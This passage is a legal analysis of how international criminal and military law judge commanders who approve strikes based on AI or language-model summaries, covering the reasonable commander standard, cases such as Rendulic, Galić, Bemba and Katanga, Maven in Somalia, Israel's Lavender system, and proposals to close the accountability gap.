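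The captain cannot use the lawyer's approval as a defence, because the captain supplied the facts behind it. Legal review is also not good evidence that the facts were right. Hours after the Kunduz strike, an officer reviewed the gunship's recording with his legal adviser and believed that the crew had followed the correct procedure, but the full investigation found that they had not. An adviser can reduce the danger by writing down what the opinion assumes. For example, "Lawful if no part of the compound is in medical use" would have given the colonel something specific to verify.

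## Judging the commander: the reasonable commander standard

The colonel in the compound case read a page that did not mention the clinic and approved the strike after four minutes. Investigators would judge that decision by the reasonable commander standard, which tests whether a commander decided as a reasonable commander would have with the information reasonably available at the time. No treaty contains the test in those words. Judges, governments and military lawyers developed it over several decades from cases in which a commander's information came from people, maps and radio.

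### From Finnmark to Sarajevo

The standard is usually traced to the acquittal of the German general Lothar Rendulic on one charge. In late 1944 he was withdrawing an army from Finland into northern Norway. Germany had recalled four of his best divisions, cutting his strength by about half, and the Soviet troops pursuing him could use ships and land routes to cut him off. Cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. Rendulic removed most of the population of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county, and destroyed its houses, roads and ports so that the pursuers could not use them. The Soviet troops never followed in the strength he expected.

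A US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic with other generals in 1947 and 1948. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges accepted that the destruction in Finnmark might well look unnecessary in retrospect. But they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and a mistaken decision within "the limits of honest judgment" was not a crime. They did expect him to have considered all the factors and possibilities, and they cited the gun emplacements still visible in Finnmark as evidence that his troops had expected an attack. The tribunal still sentenced him to 20 years on other counts, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7*.

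The Swedish Defence University's *Honest Errors* (2021) calls the "Rendulic Rule" a key principle of modern customary law. The original finding was narrower, because the charge concerned the destruction of property and the judges saw no evidence that the evacuation had directly killed anyone. Lawyers who cite the rule to defend a strike that killed civilians are extending it beyond that finding.

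The same judgment contains a much stricter passage, about generals who govern occupied territory. If the reports they receive are incomplete, they must ask for more, and they cannot plead ignorance that results from not asking. An army commander also cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports received at his headquarters. Taken literally, this second rule would mean the colonel knew about the clinic, because the headquarters held the six-year-old report. That is probably too harsh, because the tribunal had in mind reports that subordinates sent up for the general's own attention, whereas a modern headquarters holds far more documents than its commander could read. The duty to ask for more fits the colonel's case better. The judges applied it to reports whose "inadequacy appears on their face", and a court might find that the one-page summary of 40 reports, which gave no dates or sources,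 was inadequate in this way.

In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. Under the judgment, ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), an attack is disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who honestly believes an attack is proportionate can still fail this test by ignoring much of that information. The judges also held that forces must not attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant.

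The duty of precautions in the First Additional Protocol depends on what is "feasible". When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the word means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, and that commanders have to rely on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them from all sources.

For an American colonel, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual matters more. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, part of an Articles of War series from the US Military Academy at West Point, reports that the main change requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Another Articles of War post reports that the Pentagon's general counsel called this a legal duty. The Pentagon added that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

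Another commentary in Articles of War notes that the manual still omits "reasonably" before "available". The omission could matter to the colonel, because it lets a defence lawyer argue that only the page on the screen was available and a prosecutor argue that every document in the building was.

### The standard applied to the colonel

A colonel who had heard of the clinic and chose not to ask about it fails the requirement of good faith. That requirement will seldom decide a case about a language model, because most officers who trust a model's fluent advice do so honestly.

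The information reasonably available to the colonel included anything the colonel could have learned by asking a short question. If the colonel had asked whether the captain had read the reports, a truthful captain who hadn't would have said so.

Whether verification was feasible depends on why the colonel took only four minutes. If the compound was a fixed site and nobody there was about to attack, the colonel could have waited two hours while the captain went through all 40 reports. If someone was firing rockets from the courtyard, even four minutes may have been a long time to wait.

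The rule against hindsight forbids judging the colonel by the death toll or by what analysts learned afterwards. The colonel is still expected to have known what officers generally knew beforehand, including that language models leave things out. The colonel could therefore have foreseen that the page might omit something important, though not this particular omission. Investigators already know about the clinic, so every clue to it looks obvious to them. They could reduce that bias by giving the page to several officers who don't know the outcome and counting how many ask for a further check.

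### What a commander needs to know about the model

No published judgment seems to have applied the standard to a language model's output, so what the standard requires has to be worked out by analogy. Commanders needn't understand a radar's electronics, but they should know its range and that it cannot detect targets behind a hill. By the same reasoning, they should know a language model's tested error rate, the age of its data, the tasks it does badly and what it left out.

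The error rate has to come from a similar task. The colonel needs to know how often the model omits signs of civilians when it summarizes a file of this size, and a high score on a general test doesn't show that. Often nobody will have measured this, especially if a force starts using models within weeks of their release. A reasonable commander would then treat the summary as unchecked.

A single overall figure can also mislead, because performance varies with the setting. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), citing Katrina Manson's book on the programme, reports that Maven's first computer-vision models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, in new terrain under uncertain conditions. A commander who knew only their average accuracy in familiar places would have overestimated them most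 just after moving somewhere new.

The age of the data is the age of the evidence about each part of the target. The label "Database updated this morning" may only mean that a computer copied old entries overnight. The age of the clinic report was a reason to order new imagery rather than drop the report.

Nobody can list everything a summary leaves out, but the staff can list the attached reports it does not cite. If the captain's page had cited 31 of the 40 reports, someone could have read the other nine in 27 minutes, at three minutes each. The clinic report would probably have been among the nine.

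A colonel can't run these tests personally, so the people who field the model have to supply the results. If they don't, they bear much of the blame for the colonel's ignorance. The colonel still has to ask for the results, and to be more cautious when nobody has them.

### How many civilian sites get through

Suppose a headquarters has a list of 1,000 sites that were once military. Of these, 800 still are and 200 have become civilian. A model reads the file on each site and labels it. It gives the label "military" to 95 per cent of the sites that are still military, which is 760, and to 30 per cent of the civilian ones, which is 60. The share of sites labelled "military" that are in fact civilian is

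$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.30}{0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.06}{0.82} \approx 0.073,$$

or about 7 per cent. The model has labelled 900 of the 1,000 sites correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy, even though it got three in ten of the civilian sites wrong. A program that called every site military would score 80 per cent.

Analysts now check each of the 820 sites independently, for example with new imagery. The check passes 90 per cent of the military sites and 10 per cent of the civilian ones, which leaves 684 military sites and 6 civilian ones. The civilian share falls to 6 in 690, or 0.9 per cent. The check takes analysts' time and wrongly holds back 76 real military sites.

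The result depends on the check being independent. If the checkers consult the same outdated database as the model, they might pass 90 per cent of the civilian sites too. Civilian sites would then make up 54 of the 738 that pass, or 7 per cent, the same share as before the check. The CIA's database check before the Belgrade embassy bombing was circular in this way.

The age of the list can matter as much as the quality of the model. The same model and the same independent check give very different results on other lists:

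| Share of listed sites still military | Civilian share after the model | Civilian share after the model and the check |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 24% | 3.4% |

The law does not set an acceptable chance that a target is civilian. A commander who has only the model's label faces roughly a 1 in 14 chance that the site is civilian, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as doubt. They may not need to settle the question, because if a check would have reduced the chance to 1 in 115 and there was time for it, the duty of precautions required the check either way.

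### Does a recommendation displace the commander's judgment?

These sums concern what a building is used for, which is a question of fact. Proportionality also requires a value judgment. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that AI decision-support systems threaten to displace that judgment.

Dorsey argues that a commander has to weigh lives against military advantage afresh in each case because the two have no common unit, and she thinks the law makes this difficult on purpose. Armed forces had already started turning this judgment into numbers before they had AI. For example, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. AI systems can estimate those deaths faster and for many more targets. A commander who sees an estimate first tends to stay close to it even when new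 information suggests a different one, a bias known as anchoring. Commanders who repeatedly accept the output may also lose the skill of judging for themselves. Eventually a calculation may appear to justify an attack even though nobody has made the judgment the law requires.

Anchoring is the most convincing part of Dorsey's argument, because a single estimate is enough to anchor a busy officer. The loss of skill is more speculative, and the study she cites for it concerns AI-assisted design work. Her description also fits language models imperfectly, since they mostly produce prose. That may make the problem worse, because a colonel can ask how someone arrived at "four expected deaths", while "low risk to civilians" anchors the reader just as well and gives much less to question.

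Her argument is strongest against systems that recommend actions. A complete factual summary leaves the weighing to the colonel, but a recommendation such as "Strike tonight with the smaller bomb" already implies that the advantage is worth the expected harm. A colonel who checks only whether that advice looks sound has not considered whether the harm would be excessive. In an ordinary planning program, an engineer chose how to weigh harm against advantage and can explain the choice, but nobody made that choice in a language model, so there is no one to ask. A recommendation can also hide options, such as waiting until the clinic closes for the night.

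Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy thinks lawyers also overestimate the human decision-maker. In Articles of War's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), she writes that the law of war assumes a rational decision-maker in control of the technology, but these systems influence users without their noticing. Her example is a system that mistakes a disabled civilian's way of walking for a threat. A commander who shares the assumptions built into the system about how people move will probably miss the error. She still believes such systems could help protect civilians, mostly in decisions made well above the tactical level.

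Commanders can limit anchoring and still use a model's recommendations. The colonel could have written down an estimate of the number of civilians nearby and the value of the target before reading the model's advice. This would have taken a few minutes, though it would not have revealed the clinic.

Defenders of these systems can reply that commanders have always relied on sources they could not check. An intelligence agency will not name its informer, and an ally may share a conclusion without the intercept it came from. The law has never required a commander to verify everything personally, and Rendulic's judges excused him although he knew little about Soviet intentions. This is correct, but it shows only that a source can be reasonable to use even if the commander cannot check it.

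But intelligence staffs have ways of handling opaque sources. NATO forces grade a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of each item from 1 to 6. A grade of F6 means that nobody could judge the source or the item. A language model can merge an A1 report and an F6 report into one sentence and drop both grades. The colonel's ignorance also came from a choice by the colonel's own side to replace 40 reports with a page, whereas Rendulic's came from weather and the enemy. Relying on the page would be much easier to defend if it kept the grades and somebody had tested the model on similar files.

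### Following advice and rejecting it

A commander can follow or reject a model's advice, and that advice can turn out to be right or wrong. The consequences in each of these four cases depend heavily on whether the model advised a strike or warned against one.

| The colonel's response | The model advised a strike | The model warned of civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed advice that was right | The strike hits a lawful target. Approving it unchecked was still careless | The colonel holds fire and civilians live |
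| Followed advice that was wrong | Civilians die. A reasonable commander might have checked | A lawful target survives, and nobody has broken the rules on attacks |
| Rejected advice that was right | A lawful target survives. The colonel's competence may be in question | Civilians die after a warning. The colonel needs a good reason |
| Rejected advice that was wrong | Civilians live because the colonel doubted the page | The strike hits a lawful target. This was careful only if the colonel had looked into the warning |

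The law of war limits attacks but doesn't require a commander to make them, so holding fire by mistake doesn't breach the rules of distinction, proportionality or precautions. The mistake can still be disastrous, for instance if the enemy then shells the colonel's own troops, and superiors may remove an officer for it.

A colonel who approves an unchecked page in four minutes has taken the same care whether the page turns out to be right or wrong. Without hindsight, the verdict on that care should also be the same. In practice, investigators arrive only after deaths, so they criticise only the careless officers whose approvals ended badly. A command could correct for this by reviewing a random sample of approvals that went well, perhaps one in 50. It would also learn how much checking its colonels normally do, which a court needs to know to decide what is reasonable.

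Rejecting a correct warning is the most serious of these cases, because the colonel cannot argue that the information was unavailable. The colonel may still have had a good reason, such as drone footage from that morning showing the wing stripped and empty. A reason recorded before the strike will carry more weight than one offered afterwards. Whether the colonel also committed a crime depends on intent and knowledge. Legally, a credible warning counts the same whether it comes from a model or a sergeant, though jurors may react differently to an officer who overrode a machine.

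### Could a commander have a duty to consult a model?

If a model finds civilian sites that people miss and takes two minutes to run, it is hard to argue that consulting it was not feasible. H. W. Meerveld and colleagues titled a 2023 article *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*. Lawyers have had a similar debate about guided bombs. The usual view is that no rule obliges a state to buy them, but a commander who has them may have to use them where they would spare civilians.

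The invented list of 1,000 sites illustrates what such a duty might involve. With the independent check alone, 720 military and 20 civilian sites would pass, a civilian share of 2.7 per cent. Adding the model reduces the 20 to six but also wrongly holds back 36 more military sites. A commander who had the model available and did not run it would have to explain the 14 civilian sites it would have held back. The model alone lets 60 civilian sites through, three times as many as the check alone, so a commander could not fulfil the duty by consulting the model instead of checking.

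A duty to heed the advice goes further, and it makes sense only for warnings. The model labels 180 of the 1,000 sites as no longer military, and 140 of them (78 per cent) are civilian. With warnings that accurate, no reasonable commander would strike one of those sites without having it checked first. A commander should not defer in the same way to the label "military", because the law presumes that a site is protected and the label is wrong for one site in 14.

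Frequent false alarms would weaken even this limited duty. If the model wrongly flagged half of the military sites, it would issue 540 warnings, and only 26 per cent would be right. Commanders would soon stop reading the warnings, and they would have some justification for doing so.

No government appears to recognise a legal duty to consult a language model before an attack. Justifying such a duty would require evidence that the model reduces harm in real operations as well as in tests.

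### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

Field evidence is scarce, and most of it concerns computer vision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars, examined Somalia, where US forces began using Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures. In the two years before Maven was introduced, Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to US forces and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it documented 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

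Most of the rise in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. Before Maven there were 0.39 documented civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the extra strikes and 19 to a higher toll per strike. The change in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain. The published fractions are consistent with 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153. With counts that small, a 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points lower to 17 higher, so the share may not have changed.

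A before-and-after comparison can show that harm rose, but it cannot separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that in 2017 the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which allowed more offensive strikes with less vetting by other agencies. Previously, the military could strike only people who posed a threat to the United States, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. Bot Mutiny adds that lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes.

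The increase had also begun before Maven was in use. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's number, and most of that year had passed by December 2017. Looser rules could account for the whole rise. Even if each detection was accurate, Maven could also have contributed by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes.

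Shabibi's conclusion is more cautious than the headline figures might suggest. He finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which counts against the claim that such systems are already proven but does not establish that they made strikes worse. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but its reply, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, contains no figures.

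Shabibi's article describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still needed a reason to believe that the people in it were fighters.

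A better study would compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outside researchers cannot make that comparison.

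## When a wrong decision becomes a crime

Suppose investigators conclude that no reasonable commander would have approved the compound strike based on one unchecked page. The colonel has then broken the duty of precautions but has not necessarily committed a war crime. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), does not list failing to verify a target as a war crime. The closest crimes it lists are attacking civilians and launching a disproportionate attack. To prove either, a prosecutor has to show what the colonel intended and knew, and at the ICC carelessness is not enough.

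### Attacking civilians

The Rome Statute makes it a crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians, and related provisions protect civilian buildings and hospitals. Under Article 30, crimes in the treaty normally require intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A colonel who honestly believes that a compound holds only fighters does not intend to attack civilians. Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts excludes guilt if it removes the intent or knowledge, and the article does not require the mistake to be reasonable.

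The ICC's judges have interpreted these words strictly. They generally require a high degree of certainty about the criminal outcome (Coco 2026, *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*). In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the court refused to extend liability to people who foresee a harmful result and accept the risk (Zamani 2025, *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*). An earlier decision in the same case set an even stricter standard for attacks on civilians by requiring direct intent, meaning that the attacker set out to hit them (Bo 2025, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*).

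Other courts have accepted recklessness, which means going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk. The First Additional Protocol outlaws attacking civilians "wilfully", and the Red Cross commentary on it counts recklessness as wilful. The Yugoslavia tribunal took the same view in the cases of Galić, the general who besieged Sarajevo, and Pavle Strugar, whose forces shelled Dubrovnik. But as Coco notes, the commentary excludes ordinary negligence, in which a man acts "without having his mind on the act or its consequences". A colonel who approves a page of a language model's fluent advice in four minutes at the end of a long night could be negligent in this sense.

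The table shows how both standards apply to the compound strike, assuming that the colonel attacked the wing containing the clinic and that only civilians were there.

| The colonel's state of mind | At the ICC | At a court that accepts recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to kill the people in the clinic | Guilty | Guilty |
| Was practically certain that they were civilians | Probably guilty | Guilty |
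| Had heard of the clinic, thought it might still be open and struck without asking | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Knew that language models leave things out, but had no particular reason to doubt this page | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Never thought about it | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The colonel who knows only that models leave things out is taking what the lawyer Jonathan Kwik calls a generic risk. Zamani reports that Kwik recommends rigorous technical training so that commanders understand a system's actual limits. Such training would also make convictions easier, because a colonel who had learned that summaries of this kind often omit protected sites could no longer claim only a vague awareness of the risk.

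Official judgments on American strikes already differ on what state of mind makes a wrong decision a crime. CENTCOM looked for intent after Kunduz, whereas the UN mission on Minab thought awareness of a substantial risk was enough.

Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so an American officer would more likely face a court-martial than an ICC trial. Under US military law, culpable negligence is enough for involuntary manslaughter, which is a lesser charge than a war crime but easier to prove against a careless colonel. The defence would reply that killing in the proper performance of a military duty is lawful. The two sides would argue about whether an approval that took four minutes was proper performance. Prosecutors rarely bring such charges over air strikes, and brought none over Kunduz.

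### Disproportionate attacks

A colonel who knew that the clinic was open might still have aimed at fighters in another wing. In that case, the relevant crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage. The ordinary rule of proportionality contains neither "clearly" nor "overall", so an attack can break the rule without being a crime.

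Recklessness matters less here, because the First Additional Protocol also requires knowledge for its version of the offence. The dispute is over what the attacker must know. In Galić's case, the judges asked whether the attacker knew of circumstances in which excessive casualties were to be expected. A footnote in the ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, which the court's member states adopted to help its judges, seems to require that the accused also made the value judgment that the harm was excessive. On a literal reading, a colonel who never weighed the harm, because a model's recommendation appeared to take it into account already, would escape conviction. Judges may well reject that reading, because it would favour officers who gave the harm the least thought.

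*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes an Israeli strike in Gaza in late 2023. Israel used an experimental audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, from his phone calls. Officers approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy think the case shows how AI complicates accountability, but on this account the software mattered little to the officers' *mens rea*. The warnings are evidence that the officers expected heavy civilian losses, and a court would have to decide whether those expected losses were clearly excessive for a target of Biari's rank.

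### Lavender and the Gospel: accepting a known error rate

Most commanders who use AI know that it makes mistakes, so whether a wrong decision is a crime depends largely on whether knowing an error rate amounts to knowing that civilians will die. The best-known case is Israel's use of Lavender to list people and the Gospel to list buildings as potential targets. Neither system is a language model, but a language model would raise the same legal problem.

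In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published accounts by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the target lists produced by the Lavender software. It did not require them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen a name or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that it was a man. The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. Fortune (2024) adds that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people, but warns that it could not verify the officers' accounts. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using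 AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an earlier +972 report that described another system, the Gospel, as generating targets "almost automatically".

Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists. The military said it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, since an army can have such a directive while its officers spend 20 seconds on a name.

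Suppose that the officers are right and that the errors are independent of one another. An officer who approves a single name will probably be right about it. After 44 names, which take less than 15 minutes at that pace, the chance that at least one was wrong is

$$1 - 0.9^{44} \approx 0.99.$$

Attacks on all 37,000 people would have hit about 3,700 by mistake. A prosecutor could argue that whoever authorised the use of the whole list was practically certain that some of those attacked would be civilians, which sounds like a result that "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The defence would answer that the officers aimed every attack at someone they believed was a militant. If statistical certainty across a campaign were enough, every commander in a long war would be guilty, because human analysts make mistakes too.

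At the ICC the defence probably has the better argument, because the crime is directing a particular attack at civilians. Its argument is much weaker where recklessness is enough, because the court would then ask whether the risk was justified. Checking each of the 37,000 names for an hour would have taken 100 analysts about 46 eight-hour days. That is slow, but the law did not require the army to attack anyone before the check was finished. The risk would also be harder to justify because many of the people listed had low ranks.

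A court would first need to establish what the 10 per cent error rate measured. One officer whom Scharf and Bazzy quote said the numbers "changed all the time", because they depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. A broader definition can lower the measured error rate without reducing the number of people killed.

For the colonel in the compound case, the equivalent evidence would be a test report. If the colonel had read in it that summaries of this kind omit protected sites 30 per cent of the time, and had still approved the page unchecked, a court that accepts recklessness might convict. Without the report, the court would probably acquit. A rule that depends on actual knowledge therefore gives a command a reason not to test its models, which is one of the strongest arguments for reforming the law.

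### Command responsibility, step by step

Command responsibility seems to offer a way round the problem, because courts can use it to convict a superior who intended no crime. Zamani traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had murdered many thousands of civilians in the Philippines. The American advance had cut much of his communications, and the prosecution did not need to prove that he had ordered the killings. A US military commission convicted him of failing to control his troops. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the Army hanged him in February 1946. In his dissent, Justice Frank Murphy objected that the charge did not even allege that Yamashita knew of the crimes.

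Article 86 of the First Additional Protocol addressed part of that objection in 1977. Under it, superiors are responsible if they knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen. Article 28 of the Rome Statute is wider for military commanders, who can be guilty if they "should have known". Civilian superiors, who in many systems include the defence minister, are responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

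Under Article 28 the prosecutor first has to show that subordinates committed a crime. For a military commander the remaining steps are these:

1. **Control.** The commander had effective control over those subordinates, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish what they did.
2. **Knowledge.** The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
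3. **Failure.** The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation.

The final step decided the ICC's leading case, against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own militia. In 2002 he sent troops to the Central African Republic, where they killed, raped and looted. The court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years, but in June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for him to investigate crimes from another country. They also held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that a court must identify what he should have done in the actual circumstances. The judges disagreed about whether the commander's failure must also have helped cause the crimes, a question Coco describes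 as still controversial.

A language model cannot count as a subordinate under this test, because it cannot commit a crime. Coco follows the legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro in treating control over a weapon or an algorithm as different in kind from control over people. A model has no *mens rea*, and a commander can withdraw it from use but cannot punish it. If the captain in the compound case was merely careless and the colonel was honestly mistaken, a general above them has no subordinate's crime to answer for, however badly he supervised the headquarters.

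Command responsibility still applies when staff misuse a model. Suppose that officers in a targeting cell want certain clinics destroyed, and give the model a standing instruction to omit any mention of medical use from its summaries. A colonel approves the strikes in good faith. The officers have committed the crime by using the colonel as an innocent instrument. Their general becomes liable if he should have known about the crime and did nothing. Three strikes on clinics in a month, all based on the cell's summaries, ought to have prompted him to ask questions. After Bemba's acquittal, the prosecutor would have to specify what the general could have done at the time, such as withdrawing the instruction, suspending the officers and calling in the military police.

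Under the present law, the general can be held responsible if he should have known about the officers' crime, but it is not enough that he should have known about a technical fault in the model. Coco points out that it is also unclear how much technical foresight judges would expect of a commander.

### Three proposals to close the gap

Coco's 2026 article is the most cautious of three published that year. He tests the existing forms of criminal participation on invented scenarios. In one, a general deploys an autonomous weapon that he knows has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a direct perpetrator if the Yugoslavia tribunal's recklessness standard applied. Because the weapon is an instrument rather than a person, Coco rejects the argument other lawyers would make, that the general acted "through another person" (a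 form of liability in the Rome Statute). He adds that the general would count as a perpetrator either way.

Coco is also doubtful about extended joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the Yugoslavia tribunal developed to hold everyone in a criminal plan responsible for further crimes that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it. The captain and the colonel had no criminal plan, and if the further harm came entirely from a machine, there would be no further crime. To convict someone of assisting a crime, the ICC requires that they acted for the purpose of helping, while other tribunals have accepted knowledge that they were helping. Coco concludes that the law works well for people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes but badly for those who take risks with it. He suggests that states consider lower mental thresholds for guilt in AI cases.

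His reading of the present law raises few fair-trial problems. Lower thresholds of fault need not raise them either, if states enact the thresholds in advance and require the prosecutor to prove that they were met. The objection to lower thresholds is that it would be unfair to give a careless colonel the same label as a man who set out to massacre villagers.

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close the gap without a new treaty. They would treat a decision-support system as a "digital subordinate". Its commander would have a duty to monitor it, look for information about its faults, and make sure that developers designed and tested it to respect the law. Only people could be punished. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because each controls part of what the system does. Anyone in that chain who should have known that the system would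 produce unlawful attacks could then be guilty.

Treating software as a commander's subordinate under Article 28 of the Rome Statute asks too much of judges. The article covers crimes by "forces" under a commander's control, and if the software commits no crime, the commander has nothing to prevent or punish. Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Even if that article does not strictly govern forms of liability, people should be able to find out in advance what the law punishes. A procurement officer who bought a summarising tool in 2024 could hardly have foreseen that a court would later treat her as its commander.

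Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the system as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly contributed to it would be accessories. Their precedent is Katanga's conviction in 2014 for helping to arm the fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him under Article 25(3)(d), which covers contributions to crimes by a group with a common purpose. But the fighters were men who intended to kill civilians, and Katanga knew it. Coco notes that the article refers to a "group of persons", so it does not easily extend to a machine.

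Katanga's conviction is also an awkward precedent because the fairness of his trial was disputed. The prosecution had charged him as a principal. After both sides had finished presenting evidence, the judges announced that they might change the form of liability. One of them, Christine Van den Wyngaert, dissented because she thought this made the trial unfair.

Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, under which a court could convict without proof of fault. They have good reasons, since it would abandon the idea that grave crimes require a guilty mind, and states would have to amend the Rome Statute. They also argue that accessory liability would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of a system's faults. Only a "should have known" standard would do that, because an officer who avoided the test results could escape liability under a standard of knowing contribution. Scharf and Bazzy extend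 the "should have known" standard to accessories in part of the article, but the text of Article 25 gives little support for this.

*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes a "rebuttable presumption of recklessness" for commanders who authorise high-risk decision-support systems or fail to prevent their use. A commander would be liable unless he showed that he had deployed the system with due diligence. Cho presents this as a way to keep liability tied to fault while avoiding the difficulty of proving what happened inside an opaque system. The proposal has practical appeal because the headquarters usually holds the test results, logs and training records, and commanders would have a strong reason to keep them.

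At the ICC, however, the proposal conflicts with the Rome Statute. Article 66 places the burden of proof on the prosecutor, and Article 67 protects the accused from any reversal of that burden and from "any onus of rebuttal". Presuming recklessness would also achieve little as long as Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. States would therefore have to change both the protections of the accused and the required mental element.

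National courts have more room to use presumptions. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a drug-smuggling case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that criminal law may use them within reasonable limits. A presumption could still be unfair to the colonel, because the vendor may hold the test results and the government may refuse to declassify the records that would show due diligence. A country that adopted Cho's idea would need to guarantee the accused access to that evidence, or drop the case if it could not.

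A separate, lesser offence would avoid most of these difficulties. Coco mentions that some commentators regard superior responsibility as a dereliction of duty rather than a share in the subordinate's crime. Germany's code of international crimes has such an offence. A commander who negligently fails to supervise subordinates who commit crimes under the code faces up to three years in prison. A country could also make it an offence to approve a strike based on a machine-drafted summary without a check that its rules require. The prosecutor would still have to prove the breach, but officers would know the rule beforehand, and the conviction would reflect what the colonel did. American military law already has a similar offence, dereliction of duty.

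### Would human mistakes leave the same gap?

Many writers assume that AI weakens criminal responsibility. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) argues that AI disrupts the lines of control and intent on which that responsibility depends. It cites the reported use of Claude in operations linked to Iran.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller doubts that this makes much difference. Heller (2023), *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, is about weapons that select targets themselves, but its argument also applies to advice. As Bo quotes him, a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" is not a war criminal if it turns out to be civilian, and neither is one who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. War has therefore long involved deaths for which no one is criminally liable. Heller thinks a gap in liability caused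 by autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers.

Bo accepts that the gap is old but denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it partly to law aimed mainly at intended harm, and partly to governments' unwillingness to pursue unintended harm. Calling a strike a "mistake" can also hide faults in the process that led to it. Everyone involved can blame somebody else, since the analyst trusted the commander's limits and the commander trusted the intelligence. AI adds people and steps to that process. Bo also objects to comparing human errors with machine errors, because in practice they are linked. For example, the clinic was missed because the model omitted it, the captain did not check and the colonel did not ask.

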